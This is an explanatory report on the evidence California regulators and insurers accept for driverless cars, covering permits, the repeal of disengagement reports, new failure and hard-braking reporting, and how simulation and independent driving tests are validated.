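# The safety evidence regulators and insurers accepted for driverless cars, and what it suggests for AI agents

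## Who decides whether a driverless car may operate?

A driverless car drives itself on public roads with no human in the driver's seat. Several companies have built one, and the largest American operator, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, sells rides to the public. Before such a service opens, somebody usually has to accept that the car is safe enough. Companies have offered regulators and insurers counts of how often a test driver took over, miles driven in simulation, crash rates compared with those of human drivers, and long written arguments known as safety cases. Makers of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions with software or in the world, now face similar demands for proof. Driverless cars are one of the few cases in which officials have already had to decide what evidence to accept.

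### Automation levels, driving conditions and remote help

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0, the human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. A level 1 system controls either steering or speed. A level 2 system controls both, but the human must still watch the road the whole time. A level 3 system does all the driving while it is on, but a person in the driver's seat must take over when alerted. A level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop on its own if something fails, so it needs no such person, but it works only in certain places and conditions. A level 5 system could drive anywhere a human can, but nobody operates one. Today's driverless taxis are at level 4.

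An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the driving at levels 3 to 5. Under *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, the driving task includes steering, braking, watching the surroundings, planning maneuvers and signaling, but not choosing the destination.

Those rules do not apply to a company whose cars still need a human driver. Tesla runs a service it calls Robotaxi in the San Francisco Bay Area with a person at the wheel. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses paid rides, and its deputy executive director, Pat Tsen, said in March 2026 that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" (Electrek, 2026). Tesla holds the same permit as a limousine company and does not have to make the quarterly filings that the state requires of driverless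 operators.

Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its makers designed it for, including roads, speeds, weather and hours. Permission to operate depends on the ODD. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, an applicant certifies that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the ODD it has described. It must apply again before it adds a new area, type of road or model of car, changes the cars' hours, or raises their top speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

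When a driverless car meets a situation it cannot manage, a remote assistant can advise it, for example by giving it a new goal, without steering or braking. California's rules treat anyone who steers or brakes remotely as a remote driver, who needs a separate permit. Working from state data, Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars made 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. A stop does not imply a near miss, since the car may only need help with a blocked lane. This reliance on remote help means that a safe service depends on trained staff and a working data link as well as good software.

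### Who holds which power

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards that new vehicles must meet, grants exemptions from them and can order recalls. However, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and don't need federal approval before selling them. The states license drivers, write most traffic law and require insurance. This division worked well enough while the driver and the vehicle were separate. An automated driving system (ADS) is equipment that also does the driver's job, so a company may need consent from both levels of government for one car.

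A company can have federal approval to deploy driverless cars commercially and still need a state's approval to charge for rides. Zoox, which is owned by Amazon, makes a vehicle that has no steering wheel or pedals and so could not meet standards that assume a human driver. On July 30, 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption that allowed it to deploy up to 2,500 of these vehicles a year commercially. Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas the following month. Its rides in San Francisco stayed free because the federal exemption did not authorize it to operate commercially in California, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

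California divides its share of the power between two agencies. The DMV judges how safely a company's automated cars drive and decides whether they may use public roads. The CPUC decides whether the company may carry passengers in them for money. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed ruling by one of the CPUC's commissioners, traces the CPUC's power to the state constitution and to statutes on "charter-party carriers", the legal category for limousines and other hired cars. Some of the commission's rules for these carriers don't fit driverless cars well. Zoox, for example, had to seek an exemption from the 19-point vehicle inspection because its vehicle lacks windshield wipers, rear-view mirrors, a speedometer and a mechanism for adjusting the front seat.

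Cities have very little say. A company must notify local authorities in writing before it deploys. Under the 2026 rules, local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Neither rule lets a city refuse the service. San Diego's transit agency asked for that kind of say early in 2026, and the CPUC's staff answered that local control belonged in a general rulemaking, not in one company's application. In October 2026, local officials and ride-hail drivers were still pressing the commission to hand regulation to local leaders, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*.

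A company that wants to test or deploy driverless cars in California must show that it could pay a court judgment after a crash, up to $5 million for testing. It can use an insurance policy, a surety bond (a third party's promise to pay if the company fails to) or proof that it can insure itself. The DMV may suspend a permit if this proof lapses. An insurer that declines to write a policy can therefore hold back a small company much more easily than a company backed by Alphabet. The law does not require any insurer to examine the driving system before the state issues a permit.

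### One company's route through the permits

California moves companies up in stages. The table gives the permits and the main documents due under the rules in force in December 2026.

| Permit | What the company may do | Main documents due |
|---|---|---|
| DMV drivered testing | Test with a trained driver in the seat, without charging riders | Outline of driver training; proof of ability to pay damages; description of the safety case |
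| DMV driverless testing | Test with nobody in the seat, without charging riders | Record of earlier test miles, system failures, collisions and hard braking; plan for dealing with police and firefighters; description of the safety case |
| DMV deployment | Operate on public roads outside a testing program | Operational data from testing; description of the safety case; certificate that the company itself is satisfied the cars are safe |
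| CPUC pilot | Carry passengers in test cars for free | The matching DMV testing permit; for driverless cars, a passenger safety plan |
| CPUC deployment | Charge fares | DMV deployment permit; proof of insurance; for driverless cars, a passenger safety plan |

The DMV requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk in its intended use. It also sets a minimum number of test miles before a company can advance to the next stage. Companies must sign each plan or report in a deployment application under penalty of perjury, which gives the DMV a remedy if a company lies but helps less if the company is sincerely wrong.

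Waymo passed through most of these stages before the 2026 rules existed, when the DMV did not yet require a safety case. After testing with drivers, it received a driverless testing permit in October 2018. In September 2021 the DMV let it deploy, but only with safety drivers in the cars. Its rival Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, got permission at the same time to carry passengers with no driver, as Hawkins reported in *Cruise gets the green light to give driverless rides to passengers*. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* lists a November 2022 permit that allowed Waymo to offer free driverless rides.

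By then the DMV had approved an ODD covering San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. On December 12, 2022, Waymo asked the CPUC for permission to charge fares for driverless rides there. The commission agreed on August 10, 2023, almost five years after the driverless testing permit. A later court challenge to the decision failed.

The passenger safety plan Waymo filed for this last step covers the ride more than the driving. A company has to explain how a passenger will find the right car, get in and out safely and reach a human during the trip. It also has to explain what staff will do about a hostile person inside or outside the vehicle, and how all of this will work for someone who is blind or uses a wheelchair.

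Waymo has had to return to both agencies for approval each time it enlarged its ODD. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records the dates. In 2024 the commission's staff approved Waymo's revised plan seven weeks after the DMV approved the larger area, and in 2025 they did so after nine weeks. The next round took nearly nine months. The DMV approved new parts of Northern and Southern California and a new vehicle, the Ojai, on November 21, 2025. Waymo filed its revised plan in late January 2026, and in May the CPUC's staff asked about children riding alone and rider safety during a major service disruption. They approved the plan on August 14.

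### Driverless services at the end of 2026

As of August 2026, Waymo and Cruise were the only companies with permits to charge fares for driverless rides in California, and the state had suspended Cruise's, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or roughly 357,000 a week by Hubbard's calculation. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles there between July and September, nearly half of them without a rider, so how large the service looks depends a good deal on whether one counts trips or miles.

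Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in early September, bringing its total to 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October. Its report of the planned fivefold growth relies on unnamed people familiar with the company's plans.

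Other companies are well behind. Zoox charges for rides in Las Vegas but offers them free in San Francisco. Nuro, which is preparing a service with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, received a California driverless testing permit in May 2026 and later a CPUC permit to carry passengers with a safety driver aboard. According to Future Transport-News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*, Nuro has a test fleet of nearly 100 vehicles and, by its own count, is one of five companies in the state with both permits.

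### What a company must file, and what persuades the regulator

The evidence a regulator asks for is often the evidence it uses, but the two can differ. In this report, required evidence is what an applicant must submit, and relied-on evidence is what the decision-maker gave as a reason for the decision.

The DMV must approve an application for a deployment permit if the company has submitted every required item and has done enough testing to satisfy the department that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. A clerk can check that the application is complete, but deciding whether a risk is unreasonable takes judgment, and the rules set no crash rate or failure rate for it. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which documents convinced the department to approve Waymo's application, even if they knew everything in it.

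The CPUC's August 2026 approval of Waymo's expansion is easier to interpret, because its staff wrote down their reasons. Twenty-nine organizations and individuals, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving, had written in support, generally pointing to benefits such as fewer collisions and deaths. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block streets and trolley tracks, citing a San Francisco power outage in December 2025. The staff based their decision only on whether the passenger safety plan met the commission's requirements, and left the question of whether the cars could drive safely to the DMV. The approval is therefore not a finding that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers.

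For about a decade, the California DMV required companies that tested in the state to count their disengagements and report the figures every year. A disengagement is a switch from automated to human control during testing, whether for safety or as a precaution. Journalists used the figures to rank the companies, but no published permit decision cites them as its reason. In April 2026, the DMV adopted rules that no longer require them.

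## Why did California drop disengagement reports?

The DMV introduced yearly disengagement reports in 2014, in its first rules for testing automated cars on public roads. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition. A disengagement counted if the system left automated mode because it detected a failure in its own technology, or if "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take manual control immediately. If nobody was in the driver's seat, a disengagement counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required someone to deactivate the system.

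Each yearly report gave each test car's monthly mileage in automated mode and the circumstances of the disengagements. When the California DMV revised its rules in 2018, it first proposed that companies also state whether a disengagement was safety related and what kind of incident the driver had prevented. It deleted both items after public comment, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2018 rules. The totals therefore didn't distinguish takeovers that prevented a collision with a cyclist, for example, from needless ones.

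The reports left out driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation, as well as everything a company did under a deployment permit. A company that tested without filing a report could lose its permit, as a small developer called Kaizr did in February 2021, but no rule required companies to reach a particular score.

The reports were apparently based on the idea that disengagements per mile would fall as the technology matured, and that a company could remove the driver once the rate reached zero. The safety engineer Philip Koopman described this reasoning on his blog, Safe Autonomy (2020), and called it much too simplistic.

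### How the reports became a league table

The DMV published the reports, so anyone could calculate a company's miles per disengagement. Insurance Journal (2018) did this for 2017 and ranked Waymo first, at 5,596 miles, and Cruise second, at 1,214. Waymo (2019) announced in a blog post that its average had risen to 11,017 miles in 2018, and presented the lower disengagement rate as proof that its cars were getting better at handling varied situations.

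By 2021 the trade press was ranking every company that had tested. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) lists 29 companies using the DMV's data, and the figures below come from that list. The reporting year runs from December to November.

| Company | Miles tested, 2020 | Disengagements, 2020 | Miles per disengagement, 2019 | Miles per disengagement, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
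| Waymo | 628,839 | 21 | 13,219 | 29,945 |
| Cruise | 770,049 | 27 | 12,221 | 28,520 |
| AutoX | 40,734 | 2 | 10,685 | 20,367 |
| WeRide | 13,014 | 2 | 152 | 6,507 |
| Nuro | 55,370 | 11 | 2,022 | 5,034 |
| Zoox | 102,521 | 63 | 1,596 | 1,627 |
| Apple | 18,805 | 130 | 118 | 145 |
| Toyota | 2,875 | 1,215 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Several of these scores are based on very few disengagements. WeRide appears to have improved 43-fold in a year, but it drove only 13,014 miles in 2020. AutoX came third with two disengagements in 40,734 miles. If its disengagements came at random and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for its true average is about 5,600 to 168,000 miles per disengagement.

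The last reports, for 2025, produced a stranger ranking. Zoox averaged 60,682 miles per disengagement, Waymo 19,234 and Nuro 646, according to Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. Zoox's score was three times Waymo's, although Waymo was already selling driverless rides across much of the state and Zoox was not allowed to charge for them. Waymo's score was a third lower than in 2020, two years before it got a California permit to carry passengers with no driver. Its cars are unlikely to have become worse, and a change in what it was testing, and where, is a likelier explanation.

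Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, published those figures to oppose a ballot measure from Nuro's partner, Uber. The measure would restrict injured people's right to hire lawyers for a share of the payout. Nuro's average had fallen from 2,044 miles the year before, and the group called the company's results "unsuccessful". The California DMV had warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

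### The same software with four different scores

An invented example shows why the comparison fails. Suppose several companies run identical software, and each drives 100,000 miles. Each fleet would have two crashes on city streets if nobody stepped in, but the test drivers prevent both.

One company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and they make 48 unnecessary takeovers. Another tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely, and they make only three. A third gives the same instruction as the first but drives 90,000 of its miles on freeways, where its drivers take over once every 18,000 miles. The fourth tests the same way as the first, then replays each takeover in simulation and reports only the two that proved necessary.

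| Company's practice | Disengagements reported | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| City streets, take over when in doubt | 50 | 2,000 |
| City streets, take over late | 5 | 20,000 |
| Mostly freeways, take over when in doubt | 10 | 10,000 |
| City streets, take over when in doubt, report only necessary takeovers | 2 | 50,000 |

These cars would be equally safe on the same street with no driver, yet the best disengagement score is 25 times the worst. On the same streets, the company whose test drivers wait longer before taking over has a score ten times that of the company with cautious drivers. Its testing is also more dangerous, because its drivers have less time to react.

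### Criticism from inside and outside the industry

Companies had room to decide which takeovers counted as disengagements. Brad Templeton's 4brad post *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* separates takeovers that prevent a collision from those that prove needless, those the software requests as a precaution, and those a driver makes to be polite to other traffic. The rule's test was whether safe operation "required" the takeover, which left the needless and polite ones open to argument. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* cites critics who complained of "wiggle room" in the definition. *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, from the law firm Fenwick, adds that companies had too little guidance on how to describe the disengagements they reported. The DMV itself later described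 the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, which is broader than the definition it had written.

Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, as saying that comparing companies' disengagement rates was "worse than meaningless" because of the incentives it created. He said he could look good by registering in California and never testing there. To look even better, he would "do a ton of easy freeway miles" in the state and do his serious testing elsewhere.

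The best-known criticism from the industry was an essay that Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief technology officer, published in January 2020. Vogt thought the data gave the public a useful sense of what was happening on the roads, but he objected to journalists and others using it to compare companies or to judge whether a car was ready for commercial service. He argued that even a well-trained and attentive test driver could hardly avoid touching the wheel on complex city streets. He compared the experience to sitting in the back of someone else's car and wanting to grab the wheel "when something crazy happens", according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Cruise's drivers also took over at times as a courtesy to other motorists.

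Vogt accused companies of choosing demonstration routes that avoided cyclists, pedestrians and difficult maneuvers to keep disengagements down. He wanted to replace the metric with data on how human drivers and automated cars perform in the same environment, with a statistically significant comparison between them. He promised that Cruise would publish this data once its cars were ready for deployment, as GM Authority's *GM Cruise Co-Founder And CTO Kyle Vogt Says It's Time For New* (2020) reported.

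Cruise tested in San Francisco, so it stood to benefit from a measure that gave credit for difficult streets. But it still used the old measure when the numbers were good. Crowe reports that in February 2021 Cruise advertised its average of 28,520 miles between disengagements and said it had gone the last three months of the reporting year without a reportable one. Waymo had turned against the measure two years after citing its falling rate as a sign of progress. It wrote that the rate "simply can't be predictive of real world performance", because its test program mixed different vehicles, software and objectives.

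The case for the reports was that the public had nothing better. In 2020, GM Authority described disengagements as the only safety metric available to the public. Crowe accepted that companies reported their own numbers but still called them "the best information available". The reports also included some useful details. Templeton noted that Waymo's 2020 report described the interventions that had prevented a real safety incident. A regulator can learn a good deal from one account of a car failing to yield to a pedestrian, whatever the company's average disengagement rate.

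But the reports covered a shrinking share of autonomous driving, because companies didn't have to report disengagements on miles driven under a deployment permit. Waymo reported on about 3.3 million test miles in California for 2025. California State Assembly staff put the company's total, including deployment miles, at 61.5 million from 2023 through the third quarter of 2025. A 2024 state bill, LegiScan's *CA AB3061*, would have required companies to report disengagements by deployed cars too. In February 2026 the DMV still didn't require those reports.

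### How the repeal came about

The DMV's draft rules of April 2025 would have kept disengagement reports and made them monthly, according to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get A Revised Regulatory Load If New DMV Law*. The department took written comments until June 9 and held a hearing on June 10, which drew carmakers, technology companies, privacy and consumer advocates, and local transport agencies. In December it published a revised draft without the reports. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains that commenters had urged the department to collect reports of system failures instead, so that companies would not have to report large numbers of routine events.

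California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules states more bluntly that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The DMV recorded that the industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding the reports and had argued that other measures were more directly related to safety. Commenters said that test drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons, so a disengagement does not necessarily mean that the system failed. The DMV accepted this and ended the requirement.

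The companies stood to gain from losing a number that journalists and campaigners used against them. Their argument was still sound, and Smith and Koopman, who were not speaking for the companies, had found similar faults years before. But the DMV's conclusion goes further than Smith's and Koopman's. Smith criticized the comparison of rates between companies, and that doesn't show that the descriptions of individual disengagements were worthless. The DMV's milder claim elsewhere in the same document, that disengagements are no longer "the most meaningful metric", is easier to defend.

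### What companies report instead

The new rules replace one yearly count with monthly reports on system failures, hard braking, immobilized vehicles and miles traveled. Companies must also send the DMV copies of their federal crash reports and any police notices of traffic violations. Most of the new duties extend to cars in commercial service, which closes the largest gap in the old system, but companies report hard braking only for testing. The monthly duties began 120 days after the rules took effect, so companies have filed at most a few months of reports.

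A system failure is a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that stops the system from driving reliably. During testing with a driver, the company must report each time the driver takes over because of one. The report must give the time, location and cause in language a non-technical reader can follow. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires these reports "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict what would have happened. The fourth company in the example above could therefore no longer leave out a failure because a simulated replay had ended safely.

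A company could still argue that no reportable failure had occurred. If a car misjudges a gap in traffic while all its sensors and computers work normally, and the driver brakes, someone at the company must decide whether that was a malfunction or just a poor decision. The definition includes situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", so a company that read it strictly would report many more of these cases than one that read it generously. There is also still an incentive to intervene late, because if the driver waits and the car recovers, there is no takeover to report.

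Reporting hard braking requires much less judgment, because the car's own instruments measure it. A company must report any braking by the automated system that cuts the car's speed by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph) and slows it at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. Braking at that rate, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, is enough to throw a passenger forward. The report includes how the system classified the object it braked for, how far away the object was and how fast the car was closing on it.

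Sudden braking matters because the driver behind may not stop in time. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to a study cited by the California State Assembly. But the rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher, which excludes many city streets. The DMV narrowed the rule after companies objected that it would cover harmless maneuvers. It also dropped a plan to make applicants for driverless testing explain what caused each event and what they had done about it. A company can lower its count by testing on slower streets or by tuning its cars to brake just below the threshold, which would be dangerous if a car then stopped too late for a pedestrian.

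An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so a person at the scene or a remote driver has to retrieve it or drive it away. The company reports how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a rail track, and whether other cars from the same fleet had stalled within 50 meters. Before this reporting began, the DMV learned of such stops only from news reports and social media, according to the Assembly's staff.

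The definition's weak point is its requirement that a person retrieve or drive the car. During the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. But the cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depot, so many of those stops might not have met the definition. A company could also keep its count down by having a remote assistant keep advising a stuck car when sending someone to move it would be quicker. The reporting form makes the requirement less clear, because it lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways a stop can end.

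Companies can pad their miles traveled more easily than any other figure they report, although miles are also the hardest to falsify. Every month, companies must report the automated miles for each test car, separating miles with a test driver from driverless miles. These miles measure exposure, the amount of driving over which other events are counted. Without them, a fleet that stalls ten times can't be compared with one that stalls a hundred times. But the monthly report doesn't separate freeways from city streets, so a company can still improve its failure rate by adding easy miles, much as Smith described under the old rules.

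## Could simulation or a driving test replace road miles?

Companies can add miles faster in simulation than on the road. By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles with no human driver, and Waymo (2026) said its software had also driven "billions of miles in virtual worlds". Nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash, and engineers can rerun the same near miss on every new version of the software. But a regulator can rely on the results only if it knows which situations the company simulated and how closely the simulator matches real streets. An outside body could also test the car itself, much as a state tests a new driver.

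### How driving simulation works

The most direct method is to replay a recorded drive. An automated car records data from its sensors, including cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers can feed the recording to new software and see how that software would have driven. Waymo also simulates what would have happened if a test driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) includes the contacts predicted this way along with the real ones. Of the 47 contacts in Waymo's record for 2019, 29 happened only in simulation.

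Replays become less reliable once the new software drives differently from the original car. If it brakes earlier, the recorded driver behind can't react, so the simulator has to predict what that driver would have done. It also has to work out what the sensors would have detected from a position the car never occupied.

Engineers can alter a recorded scene to make it more dangerous. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo's staff stage encounters between real vehicles at a safe distance on a closed track. In the simulator, Waymo then moves the other vehicle or changes its speed until the automated driving system has to brake or swerve hard.

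Crash records provide situations that a test fleet would rarely encounter. Engineers can reconstruct the speeds and paths of the vehicles in a real crash, then simulate the ADS in place of one of the drivers. Software can also generate new crashes that resemble real ones, although the simulated drivers may not behave like people. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares a new generator with two others, LD-scene and Strive, whose simulated drivers rarely braked hard or swerved just before impact. Drivers who rarely try to avoid a crash behave more like attackers than careless drivers, so a car's failure against them is weaker evidence of how it would handle ordinary traffic.

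The newest simulators generate the whole scene with a learned model. Waymo adapted its simulator from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments, and trained it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Waymo can therefore test situations its fleet has never recorded, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado or an elephant in the road. However, its announcement contains no figures on how accurately the model predicts real events.

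### Why the number of simulated miles means little

A company's total of simulated miles means little until the company discloses what happened during those miles and how well its simulator predicts real crashes. If human drivers crash about once every 300,000 miles, they should crash more than 3,000 times in a billion miles of realistic traffic. If nobody in the simulated traffic ever ran a red light or looked at a phone, there would be far fewer crashes, and almost any automated car would seem safe. A company could also build up its total by replaying one quiet street a million times.

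Learned simulators can be too optimistic in this way. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), engineers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested two published models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes. They gave each model the path of the car that was filming and the camera image from half a second before impact. Vista showed a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In one scene where a van was about to hit the car from the side, Vista made the van disappear.

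The engineers blame the training data. Collisions are rare in ordinary driving footage because drivers usually brake or steer away before a conflict becomes a crash. Their own model, which they trained on crash videos as well as ordinary footage, showed the collision in 86% of the scenes. It also produced more false alarms, showing collisions in 8% of uneventful clips from the same video collection, compared with 2% for the other two models.

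Vista and GEM are research models, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of Waymo's simulator. But both produced convincing video of routine driving, and a regulator who watched only that video would not have noticed the missing crashes.

### Waymo's reconstruction of fatal crashes

In 2021 Waymo published *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. The researchers gathered records of fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, an area where Waymo ran a driverless taxi service. They reconstructed the vehicles' movements, then reran each crash in simulation, replacing one human driver at a time with Waymo's software.

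There was enough information to simulate 72 crashes, with 91 drivers the software could replace. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash, and it avoided every collision. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond, and it avoided 82% of the collisions and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the software-driven car from behind, as in the original crash.

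The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the software was unlikely to repeat the errors that had started these crashes. Waymo designs its cars to obey speed limits and signals, and software can't drive drunk. It could still make errors that no human driver in Chandler had made, and a study of human crashes can't find those. The researchers, who all worked for Waymo, ran each simulation once and did not model the uncertainty in their reconstructions. They warned that the results were not a comprehensive estimate of the software's effect on safety.

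The original drivers were also an easy standard to beat, since police had reported many of them as impaired. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a 2022 follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compared the software with a model of a sober driver who always watches the danger, though no real person is that attentive all the time. The comparison covered 16 cases in which the software had needed an emergency maneuver.

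Waymo's software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and cut the risk of serious injury by 93%. The attentive-driver model prevented 10 and cut the risk by 84%. Two collisions is a small difference, but the software also had the lower injury risk in all 16 cases. The model began each emergency at the speed Waymo's software had chosen, so the study compares only their reactions, not how carefully each would have approached the danger.

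### Waymo's test against an attentive driver

Waymo uses the same kind of model to help decide whether new software is ready for driverless operation. Kusano and colleagues describe the test the company ran before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The test had more than 13,000 scenarios in which someone else does something dangerous, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. In one, a person jumps from the back of a double-parked truck into the car's path.

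Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the software had to do at least as well as the model of an attentive driver in every group, on both total collisions and those likely to cause serious injury, so good results with other cars couldn't make up for bad results with cyclists. Waymo concentrated on scenarios that were neither easy nor impossible for the model. It also simulated the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and kept the best outcome, which made the model harder to beat. But Waymo chose the model's reaction time, so it set the difficulty of its own test.

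The software passed, but Kusano and colleagues do not give the scores for each group. The result can't be used to calculate a crash rate because Waymo did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur. The test also excluded sensor failures, which Waymo examines separately.

Waymo checked the simulator by running about 70 scenarios on a test track with the same software, using soft dummies in place of pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests did. This check makes it less likely that the simulator undercounts the software's collisions, but only for crashes where a dummy can replace the victim. Waymo couldn't safely check a high-speed collision between two cars this way.

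Waymo's own review is the best evidence that it still needed road miles, because road testing revealed gaps in its test scenarios. Its staff looked at 419 events from road testing in which a test driver had taken over and the simulator predicted a collision. The scenarios did not cover 106 of them, or 25%, even though Waymo had been developing the method for about six years. In 46 of those 106, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in an unusual way. Waymo then added scenarios to fill the gaps.

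Engineers at other companies also use simulation alongside physical tests. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one testing expert at each of nine companies in six countries. The experts valued simulation for running large numbers of tests and for testing dangerous situations, but they relied on real hardware and vehicles to reveal hardware failures, communication delays and the behavior of real sensors.

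### How a regulator can check a simulator

A regulator can refuse to consider simulation results until the company proves that its simulator is accurate. The European Union does this in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), its approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which include principles for judging the credibility of virtual tests. According to *Digital Twin Qualification*, a guide by the software company Validas, manufacturers must check the simulator's code and calculations and make sure that its models accurately represent real conditions.

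The United Nations takes a similar approach. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) explains that test results have value as evidence only if the company has validated the tools used to produce them. For a simulation, these include the models of sensors, vehicles and human behavior. The UN's vehicle forum adopted its first regulation for driverless systems on June 24, 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must ensure that their virtual testing tools meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). A companion proposal for a global technical regulation requires virtual, track and road testing together, so simulation alone would not be enough (summarized in GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

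Random spot checks are a practical way to test a company's claims. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, lets manufacturers use simulation to predict some of their results. It then picks cases at random, asks the manufacturer for the simulated data and runs the same cases with a real car (Euro NCAP, 2025).

Spot checks are good at exposing a poor simulator but can miss rare errors. Twenty random checks will find at least one error about 88% of the time if the simulator is wrong in one case out of ten, but only about 18% of the time if it is wrong in one case out of a hundred. A regulator could improve its chances of finding an error by choosing more of the cases in which a small simulator error would turn a near miss into a crash.

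California gives simulation a limited role. A company with a deployment permit must submit an updated safety case to expand its operational design domain (ODD). California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows the company to support that safety case with data from road testing or virtual simulation, but in most cases it must still drive at least 25,000 test miles on public roads throughout the intended ODD. The clause sets no accuracy standard for the simulator. The DMV may request more information and consult outside experts, so the rigor of the review depends on what its staff decide to ask.

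### An independent driving test

In an independent driving test, the examiner chooses the situations and doesn't need access to the company's software. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a two-part test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. The team, led from the University of Michigan, published a first version in May 2025 and the two-part version in October 2026.

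The competency test covers 14 skills, such as reacting to a car that cuts in or turning left across traffic. The examiner grades each case by how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision. For cut-ins, the team compared the required braking with 11,701 real cut-ins. A case is high risk if fewer than 1% of human drivers braked that hard. The examiner leaves out trivial cases and those where a collision is unavoidable, then runs each remaining case three times. The car fails a skill if it collides even once.

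The driving intelligence test estimates a car's crash rate by putting it in simulated traffic. The team adjusted the simulated drivers' mistakes until those drivers crashed about as often as real drivers in Michigan, at 2.93 crashes per million miles compared with 3.00. Crashes at that rate would take too long to observe, so the simulator makes dangerous moves by nearby drivers much more common and then corrects the estimated crash rate for the increase.

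The correction is a weight for each run. If *P* is the probability of the other drivers' actions in normal traffic and *q* is their probability in the test, a crash in that run counts as *P*/*q* of a crash. For example, if the simulator makes a driver 1,000 times as likely to run a red light, each resulting crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash. The average over many runs gives the crash rate in normal traffic, provided that the simulator's model of how people normally drive is realistic.

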